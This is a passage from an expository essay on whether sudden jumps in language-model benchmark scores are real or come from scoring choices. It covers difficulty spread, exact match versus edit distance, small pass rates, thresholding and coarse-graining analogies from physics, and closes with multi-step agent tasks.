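| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% |

The gain in ability is the same in every row. A benchmark can rise gradually even if each of its questions switches quickly from fail to pass. With noise of 0.25, that gain takes the pass rate on a single question from 2% to 98% as ability passes the question's difficulty. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the total spread is 2.02, and the same gain raises the benchmark score only from 40% to 60%.

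Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, uses a similar model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty b as 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). For a single question, this probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 units of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks and gives each one a slope, which is steeper when its tasks are closer in difficulty.

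Benchmarks differ a good deal in how much their questions vary in difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports standard deviations in difficulty of only 0.19 for BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and 0.29 for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. A chart of which models solved which questions had almost no visible structure for either benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the chart had a clear diagonal pattern, as expected when stronger models solve progressively harder questions.

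In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much two questions in the same benchmark can differ. They trained a series of small models and estimated their pass rates on individual problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

| Parameters | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
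| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.06% | 18.2% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.19% | 28.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% | 40.2% |

The average follows the easier problem, and the thirteenfold improvement on the harder one between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely affects it.

Averaging over questions of different difficulty usually makes a rise more gradual, but it can also create a bend in the curve. Zhao describes a benchmark whose easy questions get worse or stop improving while its hard questions get better. Suppose that over five model sizes the score on the easy half goes 60%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 60% and on the hard half 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%. The overall score is then 30%, 30%, 30%, 40%, 50%. Progress seems to begin after the third model, although the score on the hard questions rose at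 a constant rate throughout.

### Taking the single most likely answer

Developers often have a program pick the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. The model then gives the same answer every time, so its chance of passing a given question is either 0 or 1. As models improve, the result for that question switches from fail to pass, as with the four-option question in the earlier Brier score example.

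On a benchmark of 200 questions, each question that switches from fail to pass raises the score by half a percentage point. If the questions switch at many different levels of ability, the score rises in small steps that approximate a smooth curve. This corresponds to the normal model above with no noise, where the spread of difficulty alone determines the curve's steepness. If all 200 questions switched at the same level, the score would jump from 0% to 100%.

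On real benchmarks, the steps of the staircase can be quite uneven. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks, rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1, and looked for ranges with no questions. The table gives some of their results.

| Benchmark | Questions | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
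| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| BBH-5 objects (logic) | 250 | 0.128 | 0.332 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

Five gaps in difficulty between questions make up half of AIME24's difficulty range. If a model always gave its most likely answer and solved exactly the questions below its ability, its score would stay the same while its ability crossed a gap and rise quickly where many questions have similar difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that when a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, no statistical test can be guaranteed to detect the improvement better than chance, however often the evaluator repeats the questions.

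That result concerns improvements confined to the gap. In the logistic model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every question. An AI model has a 12% chance of correctly answering a question two units above its ability, and gaining half a unit of ability raises that chance to 18%. General progress can therefore show up on questions on either side of a gap if the evaluator samples answers repeatedly.

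### Declaring a benchmark solved

A cut-off on the final score, by contrast, turns a smooth improvement into a jump. Suppose a developer calls a benchmark solved at 90%. A model with a true pass rate of 89.9% gets the verdict "unsolved" and one with 90.1% gets "solved", with no verdict in between. Zhao shows more generally that a latent score can grow smoothly, in proportion to the logarithm of scale, while an indicator that is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it jumps at one particular scale, unlike P(Z > τ), which follows a curve.

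Noise blurs even this step if the evaluator has to estimate the pass rate. On 200 independent questions that are all equally hard for the model, a model with a true pass rate of 88% has about a 23% chance of scoring at least 90%. At a true rate of 92%, the chance is about 88%. The probability of a "solved" verdict therefore changes smoothly with the true pass rate, even though each verdict is all or nothing.

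The usual definition of an emergent ability leads to a similar cut-off, because anyone who uses a score to call an ability "absent" or "present" has to choose a threshold.

### Why the probability of passing is smooth

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes sharp jumps under accuracy and exact match to the metrics themselves, because "they are non-smooth, after all". The mark on one answer is non-smooth, since it can only be 0 or 1, but the probability of getting a 1 is smooth when the program samples its answers.

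Suppose an answer has at most T tokens, including a marker that ends it. The vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many possible answers, and the grader accepts some of them. The probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁), over all accepted answers y.

Shorter answers contribute products with fewer factors, so the pass rate is a polynomial of degree at most T in the token probabilities. Polynomials have no jumps or corners, so the pass rate changes smoothly if the token probabilities do. This also holds for a grader that makes random errors, because each answer's term is then multiplied by a fixed probability of acceptance.

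The sum can include many terms even if only one piece of text is correct. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can represent "123" as one, two or three tokens. A model could produce any of these sequences. Many questions also have several correct solutions, so the probability of one reference answer may be much lower than the pass rate.

The argument assumes that the program samples from all tokens and that token probabilities change smoothly with scale. If the program samples only from the 40 most probable tokens, a token's chance of being chosen drops to zero when it falls to 41st place. Smoothness depends on what models learn, so pass/fail scoring cannot guarantee it. Since models come in discrete sizes, "smooth in scale" can only mean that their probabilities lie close to a smooth curve.

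A polynomial is smooth, but it can still rise steeply enough to look sudden. If no token probability rises by more than 1% of its value, the pass rate for answers of up to ten tokens can grow by a factor of at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105, so a pass rate of 20% could rise only to 22.1%. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the limit is a factor of about 21,000.

### From loss to accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues derive such a curve from a simple assumption about loss. They suppose that per-token loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

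loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

The probability of the correct token is therefore

p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

If an answer has L tokens, each with this probability, and errors are independent, the expected accuracy under exact match is

accuracy = p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α).

For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues also score answers by token edit distance, the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that would turn the model's answer into the correct one. The expected distance is approximately

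edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

This expression gives the expected number of wrong positions, so it is linear in p. It only approximates the expected edit distance, because a shifted answer can have many wrong positions but need few edits. For example, 51234 differs from 12345 in every position, but deleting the 5 at the front and adding a 5 at the end corrects it. For answers of the right length, L(1 − p) is therefore an upper limit on the expected edit distance, although Schaeffer and colleagues treat it as a lower limit in their appendix.

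The following table applies the formulas with α = −0.5.

| N/c | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Edit distance, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.005% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 6.32 |
| 10 | 72.9% | 4.2% | below 10⁻¹¹ | 2.71 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.10 |

Between the first two rows, the edit distance for ten-token answers falls by more than half, while accuracy stays below 5%. A reader who saw only accuracy might conclude that the smallest model had no skill.

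### Longer answers shift the curve

The three accuracy columns contain the same numbers at different heights. Going from 1 token to 10 moves the whole sequence down by two rows, and so does going from 10 to 100. This follows from the formula, because

L(N/c)^α = (N/(c × L^(1/|α|)))^α.

Multiplying the length by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/|α|). On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve to the right and leaves its shape unchanged.

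The steepness depends only on α. Accuracy is 10% when L(N/c)^α equals 2.303 and 90% when it equals 0.105. The ratio of these numbers is 21.9, or 10^1.34, so N must grow by a factor of 10^(1.34/|α|) to raise accuracy from 10% to 90%, however long the answer is.

| Size of α | Factors of ten in N for a rise from 10% to 90% | Steepest rise per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 17.6 | 6 points |
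| 0.5 | 2.7 | 42 points |
| 1 | 1.3 | 85 points |

The first value is the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 for the average loss on web text as a function of parameters. The largest of the eight versions of GPT-3 has only about a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. If the loss on a task fell as slowly as the average, exact-match scoring could delay the rise in accuracy, but there would be no visible jump over that range. A jump requires a task on which loss falls much faster.

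This limits the claim that long answers create sharpness. Longer answers make the curve steeper when the horizontal axis is the probability per token. On a logarithmic axis of scale, under the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues use for illustration, they only move the rise to a larger scale, because the slowing approach of p to 1 exactly cancels the steepness gained from a higher L. On a linear axis of scale, a longer answer stretches the rise out, because it moves every point on the curve to a larger N by the same factor.

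The complete accuracy curves for short and long answers have the same shape, but the available models cover different parts of them. With one-token answers, the table starts at 37% accuracy, so a plot of the same five models would show only the upper part of the curve. With ten-token answers, it would show a floor followed by a rise, which looks more like the published examples of emergence.

The cancellation is exact only for a power law. If loss falls faster than a power law at the stage where accuracy starts to rise sharply, accuracy can rise more steeply for longer answers. If loss levels off above zero, longer answers may never reach high accuracy. With a remaining loss of 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer can be right at most 37% of the time.

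Hu and colleagues derive nearly the same formula without assuming that every token is equally hard. They give each token its own constant and add the constants up, so a longer answer changes only the total. They also consider tasks with several steps, all of which must succeed, and let the loss on each step fall at its own rate. The combined rate slows as models grow, because the loss on the easy steps becomes negligible and the step that improves most slowly determines the combined rate. They conclude that needing many steps cannot explain a curve that rises faster than the formula allows. Their proof does not cover tasks on which a model can notice and correct its errors.

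### How well the formula fits

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the same kind of curve directly to benchmark scores. With Q for accuracy and C for training computation, their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α,

where α is now a positive number and both A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. They fitted the curve to smaller training runs on 12 benchmarks and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with the largest error, 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

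This is good evidence that many benchmark scores follow a smooth curve once they start to rise. It is weaker evidence about the start of the rise, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance. They warn that composite or thresholded tasks can still look step-like, and they leave open how their formula relates to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

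We can also apply the formula to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. For any two models, the ratio of the logarithms of their pass rates is (N₁/N₂)^α, so the length of the answer cancels out. The scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (0.90% and 8.40%) give an α of about 0.97, and those at 13 and 175 billion (8.40% and 80.4%) give 0.93. A single exponent of 0.95 fits all three models well, although three points are too few to establish a law.

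On this curve, the 2.7-billion-parameter model would have had a pass rate of about 0.002%, but it scored 0.75%. Lucky guesses or a small share of very easy sums could account for the difference. The steep part of the curve can occur without a discontinuity, but only if the exponent is about twelve times the 0.076 for average loss. Exact-match scoring does not explain why loss on these sums would fall so quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested their explanation by using edit distance to score GPT-3 models' answers on other arithmetic tasks.

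### When errors are not independent

The formula p^L treats errors as independent and all tokens as equally hard. For one question with one accepted sequence of tokens, neither simplification is necessary. The probability of the sequence is exactly

exp(−(loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_L)),

provided that each loss is measured with the correct earlier tokens in place. This is the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. The assumptions matter when someone calculates a pass rate from an average over tokens or questions.

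Consider three models that each get 90% of digits right in ten-digit answers:

| Pattern of errors | Digits right | Answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in ten is wrong in every digit | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Errors are independent | 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| Every answer has exactly one wrong digit | 90% | 0% | 1 |

All three have the same accuracy per digit, but their exact-match scores range from 0% to 90%. The pass rate is higher than p^L when errors cluster in the same answers, and lower when they are spread evenly across answers. In arithmetic, errors can cluster because one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

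Errors also cluster when accuracy differs between questions. If a model gets every digit right on half the questions and 80% of digits right on the other half, its average is again 90%. Its pass rate is the average of 100% and 10.7%, or 55.4%, well above the 34.9% in the independent case. Ten digits then have the same pass rate as about 5.6 independent ones. More generally, when errors are independent within each question, p^L calculated from the average p is never higher than the true average pass rate.

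If the degree of clustering stays the same as models grow, it acts like a change in length and only shifts the curve, but a changing degree of clustering can alter the steepness or even cause a rise on its own. A model that went from the bottom row of the table to the top row would improve from 0% to 90% under exact match, with no change in accuracy per digit. The average number of wrong digits would not show this improvement, even though it would be large for anyone who needs correct sums.

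### Pass rates too small to see

A short test can miss a low pass rate, even after that rate has risen tenfold. A model that passes one attempt in 10,000 will score zero on 200 questions with probability 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 98%. A model with ten times that pass rate would still score zero 82% of the time. An evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the weaker model pass at least once. A score of zero on 200 questions is compatible with any pass rate up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

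Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution and compare it to tossing a coin. After one toss, the observed share of heads can only be 0 or 1, and after two tosses only 0, 0.5 or 1. The smallest possible change in a benchmark score based on exact match is one divided by the number of questions.

Scoring each token gives a finer measurement from the same answers. With ten independent digits, a pass rate of one in 10,000 corresponds to an accuracy of 39.8% per digit. Two hundred answers contain 2,000 digits, enough to estimate that accuracy with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The exact-match score on the same 200 answers would almost certainly be zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a continuous measure of loss to forecast accuracy because it "keeps moving while accuracy is still pinned at the floor".

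Another option is to keep exact match and take many more samples. Hu and colleagues devised PassUntil, in which a model answers a question repeatedly until it has passed r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They usually set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to 100,000 attempts. They found pass rates of around one in 100,000 in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size on tasks where ordinary scoring would have recorded only zeros.

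Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. Unlike the average over a fixed number of attempts, r/K overestimates the true rate on average, because an early lucky pass produces a very large estimate. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the mean estimate is about nine in 10,000 when r is 1 and about two in 10,000 when r is 2. When r is 2 or more, the formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

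More samples help less when guessing has a good chance of success. Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks on which a random guess almost never passes, because guessing can hide small improvements. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average score of 25% with a standard error of 3.1 points. A model whose true pass rate has risen to 27% would be hard to distinguish from a guessing model. Separating the two by three standard errors would take more than 4,000 questions.

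## Where the analogy between lost memory and sudden jumps holds and fails

The premise that coarse-graining a Markov process creates spurious memory is true, apart from exceptions such as groupings that meet the Kemeny-Snell condition. But it doesn't by itself show that coarse-graining causes sudden jumps, because a record can have unbounded memory while its average moves in a straight line, and a record with no memory can still rise steeply.

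### Two cases that separate the effects

In the earlier examples, the nerve cell switched between silence and firing with probability 3/4 at each step. Call this probability a and let it vary. In the long run, the cell is silent half the time. A two-step window is empty if the cell is silent at the first step and does not switch, which has probability (1 − a)/2. The share of windows that score 1 is therefore

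1 − (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2.

The last two columns of the table give the chance that the next window is empty after two different records that both end in a 1. If the record were Markov, the two chances would be equal.

| Switching probability a | Share of 1s | Next window empty, after an empty window and one 1 | Next window empty, after a long run of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
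| 0.3 | 65% | 25.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.5% | 5.8% |

They are equal only when a is 0.5, because each step is then independent of the one before. For every other value between 0 and 1, no fixed number of past windows is always enough for the best forecast. As a increases, the memory weakens, disappears and then returns, but the share of 1s rises by 10 points with each row.

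The opposite case arises with a cell that fires or stays silent independently at each step, observed in windows of ten steps. A window is empty only if the cell is silent at all ten steps, so this is all-or-nothing scoring, as in the sums with ten-digit answers. When the chance of silence per step rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of empty windows rises from 10.7% to 34.9%. Yet the windows are independent, so at 0.9 the next window is empty with probability 34.9% whatever came before it.

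Both cases use the same binning rule, and the two effects can also occur together. If the switching cell is recorded in ten-step windows, the share of empty windows is (1 − a)⁹/2, which rises from 0.1% when a is 0.5 to 19% when a is 0.1. The record has no memory when a is 0.5 and unbounded memory when a is 0.1, but the same formula gives the share of empty windows for every value of a.

### Order and averages

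Memory concerns the order of outcomes within one process, whereas a capability curve compares averages across different models. Shuffling a record of outcomes destroys any memory in it but leaves its average unchanged. Similarly, shuffling the questions in a benchmark does not change the score.

Lumping doesn't change averages either. The share of time that a process spends in a group is the sum of the shares for its states. In the Land of Oz, 20% of days are sunny, 40% rainy and 40% snowy. The diarist who writes only "snow" or "no snow" has a record with unbounded memory, but will still count snow on 40% of days, as would someone who recorded the full weather. If the transition probabilities change smoothly, these shares do too, as long as every state can still lead to every other.

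A benchmark does coarse-grain a Markov process, but not by lumping. Lumping assigns a symbol to the state at every step and so produces a new sequence, whereas a grader assigns one mark to each finished text and the evaluator then averages the marks. In the usual setup, the program also clears the context window before each question, so a model that samples its answers cannot carry anything over from one question to the next. The marks therefore do not form a sequence in which spurious memory could appear.

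Memory can matter within a single answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of digits right, and a right digit is followed by another right digit with probability 0.95. The chance that all ten digits are right is then 0.9 × 0.95⁹, or 57%, compared with 35% if errors were independent. If this tendency grew stronger in larger models, it would change the shape of the capability curve. The result would not be spurious, because the model would get 57% of the sums right.

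"Coarse-graining" refers to two different operations in the argument, so it does not follow that jumps in benchmark scores are spurious. The scoring rule may still produce some jumps, but they would come from the steepness of all-or-nothing scoring rather than from lost memory.

### When coarse-graining has looked like a critical point

The remaining premise is that spurious memory can pass for a phase transition. Cessac and colleagues rule out a real phase transition for a fixed, finite number of nerve cells, because correlations in the binned record fade exponentially and so the record cannot be critical. They worry about extrapolation. An experimenter might record some cells for a limited time, estimate statistics for larger and larger subsets of them, and project the trend to infinitely many cells. If the influence of the past fades more slowly as cells are added, the projection could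 suggest a phase transition.

Cessac and colleagues give no example in which this happens. Adding cells could cause it only if the cells influence each other. If they fire independently, windows in which all of them are silent become extremely rare as cells are added, but the forecast for each cell depends only on its own record, which its own silent windows still reset. The error from ignoring the distant past is then at most the number of cells times the error for one cell, and it fades at the same rate as the error for one cell.

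They also fear that binning could distort critical exponents, which are the powers in the power laws that many quantities follow near a critical point. Physicists use these exponents to sort critical systems into classes that behave alike, so a wrong exponent would lead them to misclassify the system.

*The perils of thresholding* (Font-Clos, Pruessner and colleagues, 2014) shows that a threshold can cause this kind of error. Scientists often define an event as the time a signal spends above some level. For example, a solar flare starts when the sun's activity exceeds a threshold and ends when it falls back below, although the activity never stops. Font-Clos and colleagues studied the effect in a birth-death process, a population in which each individual is equally likely to reproduce or die next. If the population starts with one individual, the probability density of its survival time t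 falls as 1/t² for large t. With a threshold of 100, timing starts when the population rises to 101 and stops when it returns to 100.

In a simulation with 1,000 such events, the durations fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.52, and a statistical test did not reject the fit. With ten billion events, the durations followed two power laws, with an exponent of 1.50 for shorter events and 2.00 for longer ones. The crossover was at 8π times the threshold, or about 2,500 units of time (one unit is the average wait before an individual reproduces or dies). Fewer than one event in a thousand lasts that long, so the smaller sample contained almost no evidence of the true exponent, 2.00. With a threshold of 5,000, even a billion events were too few to detect it.

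The false exponent appears because the population moves like an ordinary random walk just above a high threshold, and the return times of a random walk have an exponent of 3/2. The pace of births and deaths is proportional to the population, so a few individuals more or less hardly affect it when the population is large. The pace rises noticeably only when the population climbs far above the threshold. Thresholds distort Brownian motion less, since the size of its fluctuations does not depend on the level. Font-Clos and colleagues cite earlier work in which the exponent stayed at 3/2 for every threshold.

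This is a strong example of a threshold misleading researchers, because the threshold hides the correct exponent of a genuine power law. It is not an example of a false phase transition, since births and deaths balance exactly in this process, which puts it at a critical point.

### Merged symbols and averaged magnets

Narasimhan, Nathan and Murthy seem to go further in their 2004 paper, *Can coarse-graining introduce long-range correlations in a symbolic sequence?* They consider sequences of three symbols in which the chance of each next symbol depends on how often every symbol has occurred so far. Three weights that add up to 1 control this dependence. For some weights, the variance of a symbol's count grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, as it would for independent symbols. For others it grows faster, which is a sign of long-range correlations. They merge two symbols into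 one, add their weights and look up the new weights in a similar model with two symbols. Some three-symbol sequences without long-range correlations then correspond to two-symbol sequences that have them.

With weights of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, the variance in the three-symbol model grows in proportion to the sequence length. Merging the first two symbols gives weights of 5/6 and 1/6, and the two-symbol model predicts that the variance grows as the length to the power 4/3, so a sequence a thousand times longer would have ten thousand times the variance.

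But merging two symbols does not move any occurrence of the third, so the third symbol's count and the variance of that count stay the same. The merged record therefore cannot have the faster growth that the two-symbol model predicts. The calculation compares parameters of two models, and it shows that someone who describes a merged record with the wrong model can infer long-range correlations that are not there. It also deals with a different kind of process from the one in the coarse-graining argument, because each symbol in these sequences depends on the whole past.

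A related problem arises in renormalization, a method physicists use to study a material at coarser and coarser scales. A standard test case is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A renormalization step divides the grid into blocks and replaces each block with a single spin, for example by majority vote. Physicists then look for the interactions between block spins that would produce the new pattern, and repeat the step. They want a map from the old interactions to the new ones.

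Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992) proved in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* that this map is continuous wherever it exists. It therefore cannot jump at a first-order phase transition, although several groups had reported numerical evidence that it does. They also proved that in some cases the map does not exist. The block spins then have a well-defined probability distribution, but no reasonable set of interactions produces it, even if interactions may reach arbitrarily far and involve any number of spins.

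This failure doesn't require a phase transition. The Ising model has a transition only when the external magnetic field is zero, but van Enter and colleagues found the failure at low temperatures for every field strength, under certain rules that average the spins in each block. Cessac and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake such a failure for a critical phenomenon. They prove that it cannot arise in their own binned records for any finite number of cells.

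The failure also requires an infinite system. Arz (2026), in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, explains that on a finite grid, every distribution that gives each pattern a positive probability corresponds to exactly one energy function, up to a constant. The known failures mostly occur at low temperatures. It is still unknown whether the map exists at critical points, where physicists most want to use it.

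It is therefore plausible, but weakly supported, that spurious memory can be mistaken for a phase transition. These studies include examples of a false exponent, a badly matched model and a nonexistent map, but no example of lost memory making a smooth curve look like a jump.

### Finite-size scaling

Finite-size scaling is a standard way to test whether a steep curve is a phase transition. No finite system has a true singularity, so physicists measure systems of several sizes and check whether the change becomes narrower as the size increases.

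An election is a simple example of narrowing. Suppose each voter independently supports a proposal with probability p, and the proposal passes if it gets a majority.

| Voters | Support for a 10% chance of passing | Support for a 90% chance of passing | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 43.7% | 56.3% | 12.6 points |
| 10,001 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 1.3 points |
| 1,000,001 | 49.94% | 50.06% | 0.13 points |

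With a hundred times as many voters, the rise is about a tenth as wide. The curve is smooth for any finite electorate but becomes a step at 50% in the infinite limit. When plotted against (p − 1/2) times the square root of the number of voters, the curves for all large electorates overlap. This overlap, called a data collapse, shows how the width depends on size, so physicists can work out what happens in the limit.

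Font-Clos and colleagues recommend using a data collapse to detect the influence of a threshold, treating the threshold like the size of a system. They multiply the density of event durations by the square of the duration and plot the result against duration divided by threshold. Curves for different thresholds then coincide, except for the very shortest events. The common curve is flat where the density follows the true exponent of 2 and slopes where the threshold dominates. The method works only if researchers can vary the threshold and have enough data to reach the flat part.

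### What "system size" could mean for a benchmark

To apply finite-size scaling to a language model, an evaluator needs one quantity to serve as the size and another to vary at each size. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, lists run time, amount of training data and number of parameters as possible measures of size, along with subtler ones such as the number of layers and the complexity of the training tasks.

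The number of questions in the benchmark is a poor candidate. Going from 200 to 20,000 questions of the same kind cuts the random error to a tenth, but each model's expected score stays the same, so the rise does not get narrower.

The effect of answer length depends on the horizontal axis. If the pass rate is plotted against accuracy per part, its rise from 10% to 90% narrows as answers get longer, from a range of 0.195 for ten parts to 0.002 for a thousand, and moves towards perfect accuracy. In the limit of infinitely long answers, the pass rate is zero for every accuracy below 1. If the pass rate is plotted against the logarithm of scale and loss follows a power law, the rise does not narrow, because longer answers only shift the curve. By this test, exact-match scoring of long answers does not produce a phase transition in scale.

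The number of parameters could serve as the size if something else varied, such as the amount of training text. An evaluator could train models of several sizes, test each one at many points during training, and plot its score against the amount of text it had been trained on. A rise that became steadily narrower in larger models would be evidence for a phase transition in the strict sense. A table like the one for GPT-3's three-digit sums cannot provide this evidence, because it has only one score for each size and so no curves to compare.

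Even this test would leave difficulties. In physics, researchers usually vary a single number, such as temperature. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that "scale" refers to something far more complicated, which can be a body of interdependent text, a set of interdependent parameters, or both. Two training runs with the same amount of text can differ in what the text contains. Physicists also need an order parameter, a quantity such as magnetization that distinguishes one phase from another. McKenzie notes that finding the right one has often taken exceptional insight, and that plotting data from finite systems to reveal a transition involves many subtleties. A benchmark score is an obvious choice of quantity to plot, but it may not be the right one.

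### What the analogy gets right

Lost memory and sudden jumps have a similar source, although lost memory does not explain the jumps. In both, a many-to-one map hides a variable that matters for prediction. The binned record does not show whether the cell was silent or firing at the end of the window, and an exact-match score of zero does not show whether a model gets 50% or 70% of digits right.

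Both can also mislead someone who extrapolates from limited data. The thresholded population is the closest parallel here. A sample of 1,000 events lies almost entirely on one side of the crossover, just as a series of small models can lie entirely on the flat part of a capability curve. In each case the scoring rule helps determine where the change occurs. Doubling the threshold doubles the duration at which the true exponent takes over, and making answers longer moves the rise in accuracy to larger models.

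Finer observation helps with both problems. If the experimenter splits the symbol 1 in the nerve cell's record into "1, ending in silence" and "1, ending in a spike", the record has three symbols instead of two and is exactly Markov. For a language model, scoring each digit or token can reveal hidden progress, but this isn't guaranteed to be enough to predict the next model's pass rate.

Not every loss of detail is harmful in this way. In *Effects of coarse-graining on the scaling behavior*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2010) generated artificial signals with long-range correlations and coarsened them in several ways. Averaging the values within time windows barely changed how the correlations scaled. Rounding the values to coarse levels had a bigger effect, especially on anti-correlated signals, in which high values tend to be followed by low ones. At long time scales, the anti-correlated signals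 came to look random. Coarse-graining had removed a real long-range pattern, the reverse of the error that worries Cessac and colleagues.

### Emergence as a good coarse-grained description

So far, coarse-graining has appeared mainly as a source of error, but researchers who study complex systems often see it as central to emergence. For Krakauer and colleagues, a system has emergent properties when it becomes organized in a way that allows a new, shorter description that predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. Their main example is fluid dynamics, where an engineer can predict the flow of water from properties such as pressure and total mass without following individual molecules. They state that there is "no requirement for discontinuity" for emergence.

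On this view, it would be odd to dismiss an ability as unreal because it appears only in a coarse-grained description, since the same is true of the wetness of water. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the individual parts of a system do not have, and he treats emergence and abruptness as separate. Water's density changes abruptly when it boils at ordinary pressure, but he sees only a quantitative difference between liquid and gas, because water can pass from one to the other without any abrupt change if its temperature and pressure follow a suitable path. Glasses and some magnetic materials, by contrast, acquire new properties gradually as they cool.

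The objection is sound, but it uses "emergence" in a different sense from Wei and colleagues, who define it by how an ability appears as models grow. Evidence that a jump vanishes under a finer metric counts against emergence in their sense, but is irrelevant to whether the model contains a useful higher-level organization.

The two senses also call for different kinds of coarse-graining. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require a description that predicts well. The weather diary of "nice" and "bad" days meets this requirement, but the diary of snowy and snowless days leaves out a detail needed for prediction. A pass/fail score of zero has the same weakness, because it is little help in predicting how a slightly larger model will do.

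Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell also look for the coarse-grained description inside the network. One possible example they give is OthelloGPT, a model that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which is a compact summary of all the moves so far. The representation formed without any increase in scale or sudden jump in capability. The three researchers are cautious about this example because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the model used it to choose legal moves.

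A sudden improvement need not be emergent in their sense. They give the example of a program that does not work until its final control loop is in place. Adding the loop makes performance jump, and measuring the output more finely would not turn the earlier failures into successes. But the loop only completes a program built one part at a time, and the jump does not show that the program has acquired a simpler internal organization.

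## Tasks of many steps, where a steep rise is real

In some tasks, pass or fail is the result people care about, not just a grader's summary of it. After an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps) tries to repair a payroll program, the program either pays everyone correctly or doesn't. The probability of success on such a task can rise steeply even if the agent gets only slightly better at each step, and the rise is still real when measuring the steps explains it.

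### Success as a final state

One way to model a long task is as a Markov process with two final states, success and failure. Mathematicians call such states absorbing, because the process never leaves them. Let h(x) be the probability that the process ends in success if it is now in state x. Then h is 1 at success and 0 at failure, and for every other state

h(x) = Σ P(x → y) × h(y), over all states y.

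The equation holds because the process has to take a step, and what happens after that depends only on the state it lands in. If there are finitely many states and a final state can be reached from every one of them, the equations have exactly one solution, which changes smoothly with the step probabilities. If any error fails the task and each of L steps is correct with probability p, the solution is p to the power L, as under exact match.

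Now suppose that an error sets the agent back but the agent can recover. Each step moves the task one place forward with probability p and one place back otherwise. The agent succeeds when it gets b places ahead of the start and fails when it falls b places behind.

Every path to success has a mirror image that leads to failure, with forward and backward steps exchanged. A successful path with n backward steps has n + b forward steps, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵇ(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of its mirror image is pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵇ. The ratio of the two is (p/(1 − p))ᵇ for every n, so this is also the ratio of all successes to all failures. The probability of success is therefore

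1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵇ).

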